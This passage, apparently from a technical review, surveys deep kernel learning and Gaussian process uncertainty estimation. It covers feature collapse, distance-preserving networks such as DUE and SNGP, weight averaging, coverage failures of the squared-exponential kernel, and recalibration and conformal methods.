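Ober and colleagues concluded that deep kernels had succeeded in earlier work because of batch noise rather than a better marginal likelihood. This fits the models of 2016 and 2017, which used batches. It does not explain the success of Wilson and colleagues' 2015 model, which used the whole dataset at every step after its initial training. But they scored that model only by squared error, which can improve while the error bars get worse, as happened on UTKFace. In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues say that training on the whole dataset often works well, including on small datasets.

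### Feature collapse

All of these regression and classification scores come from test data of the same kind as the training data. In 2020, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues at Oxford gave the name feature collapse to what happens when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. Their paper, *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describes the problem and develops a classifier that measures uncertainty by distance in feature space.

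In a deep kernel, the predictive variance depends on an input only through its features. If a new input x∗ has the same features as a training input x₁, both have the same kernel values with all the training inputs, so the formula gives them the same variance. In the two-reading example, if a network maps 0, 1 and 3 to the same features, the variance at x = 3 falls from 0.978 to 1 − 2/2.1 = 0.048 and the 95% interval shrinks from ±1.94 to ±0.43, even though there is no reading near x = 3.

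A network trained only for accuracy can treat unusual inputs like ordinary ones. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example with two measurements, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the sign of the first determines the label, apart from occasional errors. A network can therefore ignore the second measurement without losing accuracy, but it would then treat an input with values 1 and 1,000 exactly like an ordinary one.

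Whether the model should flag that input depends on what the second measurement is. If it is a patient's blood test, an extreme value is important, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network should ignore it. The labels do not determine which case applies, and forcing the network to respond to every change in the input can make accurate classification harder. Requiring the network to be smooth does not stop it from ignoring an important measurement, because a network that gives every input the same features is perfectly smooth.

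In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) argued that training a deep kernel encourages feature collapse. Starting from Ober and colleagues' result on the data-fit term, they pointed out that the determinant of the kernel matrix is zero if two training inputs have the same features. If the fitted noise variance also goes to zero, the complexity term grows without limit. In practice, the network's limited capacity keeps this from happening completely.

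Their argument also requires that inputs with the same features have similar targets, as Wilson and colleagues pointed out later. With two readings of 1 at identical features, the marginal likelihood grows without limit as the noise variance shrinks, but with readings of 1 and −1 it falls to zero. Training therefore favours merging inputs with similar targets, as classification does when it maps all the images of a class close together.

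In a two-dimensional example with two classes in separate round clusters, van Amersfoort and colleagues marked a point far from both. An unconstrained network squashed the plane almost to a line and moved the marked point on top of one of the classes. They also trained deep kernels on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether the models were more uncertain about SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They measured the probability that a random SVHN photograph gets a more uncertain prediction than a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so guessing scores 0.5.

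The 2016 grid-based model scored 0.498 at recognising unfamiliar images, no better than chance, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.6%. Bradshaw and colleagues' model, with an accuracy of 93.7%, scored 0.876. An ordinary classifier with a different and more accurate network scored 0.932, so putting a Gaussian process on top of a network had not been enough to make it better at this task.

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

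In his thesis, Ober connects overfitting with feature collapse. If a network places all the training inputs close together in feature space, their correlations are high, so feature collapse is one way to raise the marginal likelihood. The network can then also map a distant test input close to them.

Overfitting and feature collapse can occur separately. In Ober and colleagues' experiments, the deep kernel fitted noise or accidental patterns, and its error bars were too narrow for new data of the same kind. Test log likelihood reveals this overfitting but not feature collapse, because a model can predict the CIFAR-10 test set well and still be confident about images of house numbers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore consider benchmarks such as the UCI datasets insufficient for judging uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

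Overfitting and feature collapse also have different causes. Overfitting through the marginal likelihood depends on training the network and the Gaussian process together, and on UTKFace the Gaussian process on fixed features did not get worse with larger batches. Feature collapse can occur without a marginal likelihood, as in van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 classifier, because ordinary training lets a network discard whatever the labels do not depend on. More training data of the same kind would reduce overfitting, but it would not necessarily teach the network to detect a difference that never affects the labels.

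Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is the standard way to limit overfitting in neural networks. Ober and colleagues used a small amount of it on the UCI datasets, but the deep kernels still overfitted. Ober explains that smaller weights shrink the feature space. The Gaussian process can compensate by shortening its lengthscales by the same factor, which leaves the kernel matrix and the error bars unchanged.

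## Repairing deep kernels, 2020–2026

Since weight decay does not protect deep kernels, researchers have tried other repairs. Some constrain the network so that it cannot merge distant inputs, to prevent feature collapse. Others average over many settings of its weights, mainly to reduce overfitting, and others train it on a different objective.

### Preserving distances

A feature extractor g cannot collapse if it keeps inputs roughly as far apart as they were to begin with. It is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants a and b such that, for every pair of inputs,

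a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower limit keeps the features of an unfamiliar input away from those of the training data, so the error bar can widen for that input. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a classifier that van Amersfoort and colleagues built in 2020, gives each class a centroid, a running average of the features of its training images. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives the uncertainty as 1 minus the largest kernel value between the image's features and any centroid, so an image far from every centroid scores close to 1. A gradient penalty raises the training loss if small changes in the input affect the output much more or much less than a fixed amount.

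The penalty is difficult to use because it discourages collapse without ruling it out, and its effect depends heavily on its weight in the loss. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ, when combined with a bigger network, did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Training worked better after spectral normalisation replaced the penalty. DUQ also scores each class separately, so it does not extend to regression.

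### Residual connections and spectral normalisation

A network layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The largest singular value of W is the most that W can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this value at every training step and, if it exceeds a limit c, scales W down to meet the limit. The estimate takes little computation, because multiplying a vector by W and then by its transpose turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most.

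This limits stretching but not shrinking. The lower limit comes from a residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes x + h(x). If h stretches distances by at most c, then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x + h(x) − x′ − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

A block's outputs for inputs x and x′ differ by x − x′ plus a change at most c times as long. If c is below 1, that change is too short to cancel x − x′. With c = 0.95, the distance between any two outputs is between 5% and 195% of the distance between their inputs.

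These limits multiply from block to block. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used four layers with c = 0.95 in their small 2021 examples. Four such blocks guarantee only that a distance of 1 ends up between 0.000006 and 14.5, though trained networks are unlikely to come near the lower figure, since every block would have to shrink the same direction.

The method has no guarantee for photographs, so the argument for using it on them is empirical. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit c to 3 for photographs, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy, but any c above 1 makes the left side of the inequality negative. The network also reduces 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, and any continuous map that does this gives some different inputs the same features. The researchers acknowledge that the downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that the uncertainty may therefore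 be wrong.

They did close one gap in the upper limit. Batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales each channel of a network's activations, can also stretch distances. They found stretch factors of up to about 12 in trained networks, with 95% above 1, so they limited these too.

Later work has reused the method, sometimes only in part. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses both residual connections and spectral normalisation in a model that predicts many outputs at once. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) adds a deep kernel to an already trained network and applies spectral normalisation without a residual connection. Spectral normalisation alone cannot prevent collapse, although the paper says it does, because it only limits how much the network can stretch distances. The kernel is protected in another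 way. It multiplies the kernel on the learned features by kernels on the spatial position and the raw input, so the covariance between two inputs falls if they are far apart in either of these, even if their features coincide.

### Random features and a variance that shrinks too far

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) combined spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer. Their model, SNGP, needs one pass through the network per prediction. Computing the variance adds little to the running time because SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with random Fourier features.

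To construct these features for a single input x, draw D random frequencies wⱼ from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and D random phases bⱼ evenly between 0 and 2π. Then compute

φⱼ(x) = √(2/D) cos(wⱼx + bⱼ)

The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference between their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. Averaged over the random phases, the part with the sum is zero. Averaged over the frequencies, the part with the difference is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which is the squared-exponential kernel. With enough features, therefore,

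φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_D(x)φ_D(x′) ≈ k(x, x′)

SNGP replaces x with the network's features. The unknown function becomes a weighted sum of the D random features, with a Gaussian prior on each weight, so the model needs a D-by-D matrix instead of an n-by-n one. For class labels, SNGP uses the Laplace approximation. The inverse covariance matrix of the weights starts as the identity, and each training image adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to it, where p is the predicted probability of the class and φ is the column vector of the image's random features.

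The matrix grows with the data, but the number of weights stays fixed at D. With enough images, the data determine the weights almost exactly, and therefore the function's value at every input, including inputs far from any of those images.

In an extreme case, the only frequency is 1, so the features are cos x and sin x and the kernel is cos(x − x′). The table gives the predictive variance at x = 3, two lengthscales from the nearest reading, using the earlier example's readings at x = 0 and x = 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

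| Kernel | One reading at each input | 100 readings at each input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Cosine and sine features | 0.103 | 0.001 |

Using more frequencies delays this effect but does not remove it. Inducing-point methods avoid it because they keep the original kernel. Their predictive variance includes the prior variance that remains after conditioning on the function's values at the inducing points, and more data does not reduce this part unless the inducing points move.

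Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared SNGP with an inducing-point model on a function with one input. In a region without data, SNGP's error band was wide after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as narrow as in regions with data. The inducing-point model's band was similar at both training set sizes.

Bayesian last-layer methods, which put a distribution over only the final layer's weights, have the same weakness because they also have a fixed number of features. Ober and colleagues describe them as deep kernels with a linear kernel, and report that earlier work found them hard to use for regression without considerable tuning. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) also uses a finite set of features, which a network learns by approximating the kernel matrix. This is faster than applying a standard kernel to the features, but the same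 argument about empty regions applies.

### Tests of distance-preserving deep kernels

The inducing-point model in that comparison was deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which van Amersfoort and colleagues built by adding residual connections and spectral normalisation to Bradshaw and colleagues' deep kernel. They also removed a layer that had made collapse more likely by reducing the features to 25, and applied the Gaussian process directly to all 640 features. DUE trains from random weights. With ten inducing points, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for an ordinary classifier, and increasing the number of points to 1,000 did not significantly change the predictions.

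The main test was again to use a model's uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers. The detection score is still AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. All the models in the table use the same type of residual network, and the figures are averages of five runs.

| Method | Relative running time | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 96.6% | 0.967 |
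| Ordinary softmax classifier | 1 | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 3.5 | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 1 | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| Grid-based deep kernel with constraints | 2 | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| DUE | 1 | 95.6% | 0.958 |

DUE came within about 1.3 standard errors of the ensemble with a fifth of the computation. It was clearly better than the softmax classifier, although slightly less accurate.

Much of the rise from 0.498 to 0.959 may come from the architecture rather than the constraints. The unconstrained grid-based deep kernel, which scored 0.498, and Bradshaw and colleagues' model, which scored 0.876, used VGG-19, a network without residual connections. An ordinary classifier on the residual network already scored 0.932.

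The other test was a regression task, using about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. Doctors deciding on a treatment need to know when a patient is too unlike earlier patients for a prediction to be useful. DUE predicts each outcome with and without treatment. The difference is the predicted treatment effect, and its variance is the uncertainty. Each model passed a share of the cases to an expert, either at random or starting with the most uncertain. The table gives the error in the predicted effect for the remaining cases, averaged over 1,000 trials. The shifted version is harder because the mix of cases differs between training and testing. TARNet is a standard network for predicting treatment effects, and DKLITE is another deep kernel.

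| Method | 10% deferred at random | 10% deferred by uncertainty | Shifted, 50% at random | Shifted, 50% by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUE | 0.91 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble of five TARNets | 1.14 | 0.76 | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| TARNet with dropout | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| DKLITE | 1.74 | 1.34 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the original data, deferring the most uncertain cases cut DUE's error by 47% and the ensemble's by 33%, so DUE's error bars were better at ranking cases by likely error. On the shifted data, deferral cut error by 36% for DUE, 32% for the ensemble and 45% for TARNet with dropout. DUE still had the lowest error there because its predictions were more accurate before any cases were deferred.

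### A simpler baseline and calibration under shift

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a simpler method without a Gaussian process, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU). According to *probly* (2026), DDU trains a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits one Gaussian to the features of each class. Low feature density under these Gaussians indicates high model uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures observation noise.

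*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification* compared DDU with DUQ and an ensemble, using SVHN as the unfamiliar images. DDU scored 0.896 for detection, DUQ scored 0.887 with a much larger spread, and the ensemble scored 0.829. This suggests that most of the benefit for detection comes from the features, and a simple density on top of them may be enough. But DDU depends on class labels, so it does not replace predictive variance in regression. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still recommends DUQ and DDU for high-quality estimates of model uncertainty from a single network.

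Detection scores measure only ranking, so dividing every uncertainty by ten would leave the score unchanged even if the probabilities became badly overconfident. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether single-pass methods stay calibrated as the data move gradually away from the training data. They also applied the methods to semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. The methods detected unfamiliar data well and coped with realistic images, but they were poorly calibrated under gradual shift, which Postels and colleagues see as a serious obstacle to practical use. DUE's reported expected calibration error of 1.8 percentage points was measured on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so it does not show whether DUE stays calibrated under shift.

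*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer study of SNGP, argues that distance from the boundary between classes is as important to a classifier's uncertainty as distance from the training data. An image can closely resemble the training data and still be hard to classify.

### Averaging over the network's weights

Even with constraints, maximizing the marginal likelihood can select a single set of weights that fits the noise. Averaging over many plausible sets addresses this, because the error bars widen wherever the fits disagree.

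Ober and colleagues first did this for their 200-point example with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the simulation method that Williams and Rasmussen had called Hybrid Monte Carlo. The jagged curve disappeared, and outside the data the error bars became wider than those of the ordinary Gaussian process. The model did not overfit even on a smaller subset of the points. The simulation ran for 11,000 iterations of 20 steps each, or about 220,000 gradient calculations, compared with 10,000 for ordinary training.

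Each of those calculations uses the whole dataset, so the method is impractical for large image collections. For UTKFace and CIFAR-10, Ober and colleagues instead used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which trains on small batches and adds random noise to every step so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings. They ran 100 passes through the data to let the weights settle and another 100 to collect 50 sets of weights. The table compares the averaged models with the single fitted models from the previous section, at a batch size of 100.

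| Model | UTKFace, test error | UTKFace, test log likelihood | CIFAR-10, test log likelihood | CIFAR-10, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, one set of weights | 0.41 | −53.7 | −2.30 | 0.19 |
| Network alone, averaged | 0.16 | 0.39 | −1.89 | 0.18 |
| Deep kernel, one set of weights | 0.38 | −4.7 | −1.13 | 0.15 |
| Deep kernel, averaged | 0.16 | 0.42 | −1.11 | 0.13 |

On the faces, averaging the weights made both models far better. The remaining difference between them was smaller than its standard error, so the Gaussian process added no measurable improvement beyond averaging. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian process accounted for most of the improvement and averaging added little. Training on randomly cropped and flipped photographs helped the deep kernel much more, raising its log likelihood from −1.13 to −0.64 without averaging.

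Langevin dynamics adds little to the training time, but each prediction then requires 50 networks in memory and 50 forward passes. That is ten times as much computation per prediction as an ensemble of five networks, and it loses the speed that made deep kernels attractive.

Averaging with dropout takes less memory because it stores only one network and switches off a random selection of its units in each pass. Tran and colleagues used it to improve calibration in 2018. The benefit may be smaller if the network already preserves distances. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added dropout to a bi-Lipschitz deep kernel for agents that learn by trial and error, and reported no further improvement. Its network had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

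### Training on a different objective

The marginal likelihood rewards a network for placing inputs close together, so another approach is to train the network on a different objective. *Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (2023) trains an ordinary deep kernel with guidance from the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. The guide's kernel is computed layer by layer from the architecture, so it has no fitted weights that could overfit or collapse. But because this kernel is fixed, it offers little help in learning which differences between inputs matter.

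Haule and Escudero (2026), in *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes Classification*, train the network to match its kernel matrix to the labels. In the two-class version, the target is 1 for two inputs of the same class and −1 for two inputs of different classes. One of their kernels has the form

k = 2 exp(−d²) − 1

where d is a learned distance between the two inputs' features. This equals 1 only if d is zero. Perfect training would therefore leave no distance between the members of a class, which is close to the collapse that other methods try to prevent.

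On sepsis prediction, this kernel had a calibration error of 0.229, compared with 0.262 for a kernel based on the angle between features, but it was worse at separating patients with and without sepsis. The method produces class scores but no predictive variance. It compares every batch with every other batch, so the computation grows with the square of the number of batches. For this reason, Haule and Escudero used a small network, which reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

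Meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks at once, relies on the fact that weights fitted to noise in one task are unlikely to help on the others. Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2022), in *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, applied it to drug discovery, where researchers want to predict many properties but have few labelled molecules for each. Their training repeats three steps:

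1. For each property, keep the network fixed and fit only the kernel's few hyperparameters, by maximising the marginal likelihood on a small set of labelled molecules.
2. Score the Gaussian process's predictions on other molecules with known values of the same property.
3. Adjust the network's weights to improve the average score over all the properties.

In the third step, a change in the weights also changes the best hyperparameters. Before the change, the derivative of the fitting loss with respect to the hyperparameters θ is zero. If the weights move by a small amount dw, the hyperparameters must move by dθ to keep it at zero, so

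H dθ + P dw = 0, and therefore dθ = −H⁻¹P dw

Here H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the hyperparameters, and P contains the mixed second derivatives with respect to the hyperparameters and the weights. H is small enough to invert exactly because a standard kernel has only a few hyperparameters. Fitting all the weights separately to each task gives ordinary deep kernel learning. Sharing everything across tasks, including the hyperparameters, gives deep kernel transfer, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues consider too restrictive because tasks differ.

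In the reported experiments, the method predicted significantly better than earlier methods when few molecules had labels. But it needs a large collection of related tasks, and many problems have only one dataset.

In their experiments, Zakirov and Tkačik (2025) found that training on many tasks was not enough to prevent feature collapse, either. In *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes*, they trained a feature extractor on 490 simulated neurons whose responses followed a theory of how the retina encodes images. They then froze it and fitted a small linear layer and a Gaussian process to each of 86 real neurons from a mouse retina.

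A shorter lengthscale appeared to lead the network to move inputs closer together, and closer inputs then led to a still shorter lengthscale. Two changes broke this feedback loop. The lengthscale was given a narrow prior, and its starting value was calculated only once, from the distances between features at the beginning of training.

Their other change was to leave the noise variance out of the score for held-out predictions. A large noise variance can keep the training objective from penalizing collapsed model uncertainty. Suppose a collapsed model has a posterior standard deviation of 0.05 at an input where its prediction is wrong by 0.5. Without noise, its log score is 47.9, a very heavy penalty. Including a noise variance of 0.25 lowers the score to 0.73, the same as for a model with no noise and an appropriate standard deviation of 0.5.

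With these changes, the deep kernel predicted the real neurons' responses better than a convolutional network and an ordinary Gaussian process at most training set sizes. With eight or fewer training images, a simpler model that applies one linear filter predicted better. The deep kernel also had better log scores than the ordinary Gaussian process, but the test images were of the same kind as the training images, so the scores do not measure how it behaves on unfamiliar ones.

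Zakirov and Tkačik tested the changes on one system, and they call their explanation of why the changes work preliminary. The noise-free score suited their simulated neurons, which had no measurement noise, but with noisy training data it would count random scatter as model uncertainty.

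## Testing the error bars of ordinary Gaussian processes, 2015–2026

An ordinary Gaussian process has no neural network to overfit, but its error bars can also be wrong. The theorems behind the predictive variance assume that the kernel suits the function, and in practice nobody knows whether it does. Since 2015, statisticians have studied the harder question of how often the error bars contain the function when one fixed function generates the data and the hyperparameters are chosen by marginal likelihood.

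As Pion and Vazquez recount, Szabó and colleagues showed in 2015 that when the marginal likelihood is used to tune a prior's smoothness, the resulting credible sets cannot have the stated coverage for every function of a given smoothness, though they do have it for a more regular subclass. Coverage is worse for the squared-exponential kernel.

### Coverage with a fitted lengthscale

In *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, Hadji and Szabó (2019) work with an idealised form of regression. The unknown function is a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and the data consist of one noisy measurement of each wave's coefficient fᵢ:

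Yᵢ = fᵢ + Zᵢ/√n

Each Zᵢ is an independent standard Gaussian variable, and n represents the number of readings. The prior gives fᵢ a variance of e^(−i/a)/a, which closely approximates the squared-exponential kernel. A larger a corresponds to a shorter lengthscale, and a is chosen using the marginal likelihood. The uncertainty set is a ball around the posterior mean that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

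The theorem concerns self-similar functions, whose coefficients fᵢ keep i^(1+2β)fᵢ² between two positive constants for every i, where β measures smoothness. With β = 1 the coefficients shrink like i^(−1.5), an ordinary rate, and in the worst case these functions are as hard to estimate as the larger class that has only the upper limit. If the true function is self-similar, the probability that the ball contains it goes to zero as n grows, even if the radius is enlarged by a factor that grows more slowly than √log n.

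Roughly, the reason is this:

1. The posterior follows the data for a given wave only if the wave's prior variance exceeds the noise variance 1/n. The prior variances fall exponentially, so there is a sharp cutoff at wave I = a log(n/a). Each wave below it has a posterior variance of about 1/n, and the ball's squared radius is about I/n.
2. Above the cutoff, the posterior puts every coefficient near zero with almost no variance. The true coefficients fall only as a power of i, so their squares add up to something proportional to I × f_I², where f_I is the coefficient at the cutoff.
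3. Moving the cutoff up by one wave requires a larger a, which also raises the prior variance of most waves below the cutoff. The complexity penalty for this is proportional to log n. The fit therefore stops where f_I² is about (log n)/n, although waves of squared size 1/n are already detectable.
4. The squared error is then about log n times the squared radius, which puts the true function about √log n radii from the centre.

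The fitted lengthscale is too long and the curve too smooth. The factor √log n grows from 2.1 for a hundred readings to 3.7 for a million, so the problem worsens slowly as readings are added.

Some failure is unavoidable, because no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can give sets that shrink at the best rate for every degree of smoothness and also cover every function. The failures here are a concern because they include such ordinary functions.

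Hadji and Szabó also prove positive results. If the true coefficients fall exponentially, as they do for analytic functions, enlarging the ball by a constant factor brings the coverage to one. For a much wider class, multiplying the radius by a constant times log n is enough. The class excludes functions with much of their variation in waves too fine to detect. Multiplying the fitted a by log n, which shortens the lengthscale, and enlarging the ball by a constant factor also covers the self-similar functions.

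Simulations on ordinary regression data agree with the theory. Hadji and Szabó used a true function with coefficients i^(−1.5)cos(i) and a noise variance of 0.5. They repeated the experiment 100 times and checked 95% intervals at three inputs, including the function's peak. The table shows the results with 1,000 readings.

| Method | Coverage at x = 0.25 | Coverage at the peak (x = 0.32) | Coverage at x = 0.75 | Average width |
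|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted squared-exponential kernel | 57% | 0% | 97% | 0.18 |
| Same, intervals widened by log n | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Same, fitted scale multiplied by log n | 97% | 50% | 98% | 0.43 |

At x = 0.25, coverage with the fitted kernel fell from 84% with 100 readings to 57% with 1,000, so more data made the intervals less reliable. The zero coverage at the peak is an extreme case because smoothing does the most harm there, and coverage at three inputs is weak evidence about average coverage. Even with the adjusted scale, the intervals missed the peak half the time. In a classification version, coverage at the peak also fell, from 29% with 100 labels to 12% with 500.

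### Confidence far from the data

These intervals failed where readings were plentiful, but *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) examines places with none. It uses a square running from −2 to 2 in each direction, with exact readings on a grid in one corner, from 1 to 2. The lengthscale is 2, half the width of the square. With Matérn-1/2 and Matérn-3/2 kernels, the variance rises rapidly outside the corner. With the squared-exponential kernel, it is essentially zero throughout the region from 0 to 1 and remains much smaller than the Matérn variances elsewhere in the square.

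The squared-exponential kernel treats the function as analytic, which means that its values in any small neighbourhood determine it everywhere, through the Taylor series

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + f″(0)x²/2 + …

For a smooth function, two exact readings close together give the slope, three give the second derivative, and each further reading gives another term of the Taylor series. Functions from a Matérn-3/2 process have a slope but no second derivative, so a tight cluster of readings gives only a value and a slope.

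With one input, the effect is easy to calculate from a series expansion of the kernel in Karvonen and Oates's paper. If the signal variance is 1 and n exact readings lie very close together, the predictive variance r lengthscales away is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean r² is at least n. The table gives this variance.

| Exact readings in the cluster | Squared-exponential, two lengthscales away | Squared-exponential, three lengthscales away | Matérn-3/2, two lengthscales away | Matérn-3/2, three lengthscales away |
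|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.371 | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.413 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.001 | 0.969 | 0.998 |

The rule that the error bar returns to its prior width two or three lengthscales from the data therefore holds for a few noisy readings and breaks down for many exact ones. Karvonen and Oates prove a general limit. For n exact readings placed anywhere in an interval of length w, the squared-exponential variance is nowhere in the interval more than

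2 (√2 w/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!

On an interval two lengthscales long, 30 readings bring this below 0.00001, even if they are all at one end. For a Matérn-3/2 kernel, the variance is instead at least a constant times the cube of the distance to the nearest reading, so it can shrink to zero only where the readings come arbitrarily close.

Kolmogorov and Wiener knew that the past of some random processes completely determines their future. In 1999 the statistician Michael Stein criticised the squared-exponential kernel because it describes such a process. Rasmussen and Williams repeated the criticism in their textbook but noted that the kernel was probably still the most widely used.

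The effect has limits. With two or more inputs, readings on a single line or circle cannot shrink the variance to zero at any point off that line or circle, however many there are. If noisy readings fill some small region, the variance still goes to zero everywhere, but Karvonen and Oates give no rate for this case and call the kernel far less dangerous with noisy data than with exact data.

Refitting the lengthscale doesn't help. A shorter lengthscale widens the error bars everywhere, so it cannot keep them narrow in the corner and make them wide outside it. If someone shortens the lengthscale as data arrive, just enough for the limit above to shrink at the rate of a Matérn kernel, the variance shrinks at least that fast across the whole square, including the part without data. Refitting the signal variance has the same problem because it scales the error bars everywhere. A lengthscale that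 varies across the input space could give the two regions different error bars, but it brings the usual difficulties of non-stationary models.

The tiny variances also cause numerical problems. The condition number of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and ordinary double-precision arithmetic loses significant accuracy when it exceeds about 10¹⁶. For noise-free data, adding an input gives a kernel matrix whose condition number is at least the prior variance divided by the predictive variance at that input, so a variance near zero guarantees an ill-conditioned matrix. With a lengthscale of 2 and evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1, the condition number of the squared-exponential matrix exceeds 10¹⁶ with only eight inputs. Software packages avoid this problem by adding a small constant, called jitter, to the diagonal. GPy adds 10⁻⁸ by default and GPyTorch adds 10⁻⁶,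 which amounts to assuming noise that the data do not have.

### Which kernel to use by default

Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn-3/2 or Matérn-5/2 kernel when there is no real prior information. They also list several advantages of the squared-exponential kernel and do not claim that it never works. Its formula is simple, and many of its derivatives and integrals have closed forms. It is the only kernel depending on distance alone that is also a product of one-dimensional kernels. It also avoids the Matérn smoothness parameter, which is hard to estimate from data. Computing time can also matter. Hadji and Szabó left the Matérn kernel out of their coverage tables because it took too long in their software.

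For an extremely smooth function, the narrow error bars are right, and the positive result for analytic functions supports this. Even then, Karvonen and Oates think other infinitely smooth kernels may be safer. For deep kernels, they suggest avoiding analytic activation functions (the nonlinear steps between a network's layers), because an analytic network inside a squared-exponential kernel gives another analytic kernel. They have not proved a theorem about that case.

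Their argument seems strong for simulators and other exact data. For noisy data, the coverage theorem is the better reason to avoid the kernel. Neither shows that a Matérn kernel is calibrated. Pion and Vazquez cite a 2020 result by Karvonen and colleagues for Matérn-type kernels with exact data, where only the signal variance is fitted. For functions in the kernel's function space, the error with n data points is at most on the order of √n standard deviations, so the model can still be considerably overconfident.

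### Averaging over hyperparameters

One remedy is to average over hyperparameter settings, as Williams and Rasmussen did in 1996. In the two-reading example, when both readings are 1, maximizing the marginal likelihood selects a lengthscale of 1 over 0.3, which gives a variance of 0.087 at the midpoint. Averaging over both lengthscales, with equal prior probabilities, gives a variance of 0.47 because the shorter one still has a posterior probability of 0.38.

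Averaging over kernel settings helps most when data are scarce. With more data, the marginal likelihood usually concentrates on a narrow range of settings, and the average approaches the result for the best one. Averaging does not change the kernel family, so it does not address the exponential decay that causes the oversmoothing. Hadji and Szabó proved failure only for the maximised version, but their coverage guarantee for the averaged version needs the same enlargement by log n.

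### Recalibrating with held-out data

Another approach compares the error bars with actual errors and corrects them. The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one number, chosen on held-out data. In *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023) argue that this gives needlessly wide intervals, because the lengthscale that predicts best need not give error bars of the right shape. They fit two sets of hyperparameters:

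1. Maximise the marginal likelihood on the training data, and use the result only for the predicted mean.
2. For a candidate second set, calculate the standard deviation at each held-out point and divide the prediction error there by it. The 97.5% quantile of these ratios, say, gives the multiplier for the upper end of a 95% interval.
3. Choose the second set that makes the multiplied standard deviations smallest on the held-out points, in terms of their summed squares.

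The multiplier ensures coverage for any second set of hyperparameters, so that set can be chosen to make the intervals narrow. With N held-out points, each quantile is correct to within 1/(N + 1), or one percentage point for 99 points, on average over new data from the same distribution.

On seven UCI datasets, the 95% intervals were 45% to 67% narrower than those from a single multiplier, with nearly the same calibration error. The uncorrected Gaussian process had the widest intervals on all seven, so here it overstated its uncertainty. However, that baseline may have been a poor fit. Its average log score (lower is better) on the Boston housing data was 1.6. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) reports 0.33 for an ordinary Gaussian process on the same data, although the scaling of the targets may differ. On one dataset of Facebook comments,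 the narrower intervals came with a worse average log score, 3.6 against −1.3 for the single multiplier.

Conformal methods go further and do not rely on the model's probabilities. Suppose 19 measured points and one new point come independently from the same distribution. For each candidate value of the new point, the method predicts each of the 20 from the other 19 and divides the absolute error by the reported standard deviation. At the true value, nothing distinguishes the new point from the others, so its ratio is the largest of the 20 with probability 1/20. The interval of candidate values for which the new point's ratio is not the largest therefore has 95% coverage, however wrong the kernel is.

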